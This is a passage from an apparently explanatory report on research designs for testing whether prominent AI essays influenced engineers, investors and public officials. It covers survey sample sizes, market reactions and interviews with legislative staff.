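A result for the public wouldn't settle whether the essays affected the few readers who can do most about AI. Critch thought the essay's most important audience was the people building AI, who are hard to recruit for studies. Field emailed 1,090 people to get 111 responses. At that rate, filling three groups of 4,360 would take nearly 130,000 invitations, which may be more than the number of suitable experts. His experts' views also hardly changed, whether they read a vivid scenario by Aschenbrenner or a magazine article that didn't mention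 AGI, though the sample was so small that only a very large shift would have been detectable. Researchers could instead interview engineers about why they joined a company or moved to safety work, and compare the dates of those decisions with the essays' publication dates.

To gauge investors' reactions, economists could look at market prices in the hours after an essay appeared, before other news arrived. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares at the time, so economists would have to use interest rates or the share prices of chipmakers or power companies. Even a clear jump would be hard to interpret, because investors who bought chip stocks after reading Altman might have expected more spending on AI without being any less worried about the technology.

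Officials are the hardest group to study and probably the most important. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that experiments like those of Hoes and Gilardi do not show how such stories affect institutions, including what they fund and what regulators pay attention to. One model for studying this is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which surveyed local officials in 2022 and 2023. Those surveys predate the essays, but researchers could use a later round to ask which officials had read one and whether their views had changed since. Interviews with legislative staff and drafts of speeches and bills would add evidence, especially if they showed someone citing an essay as a reason to drop or propose a safety rule.
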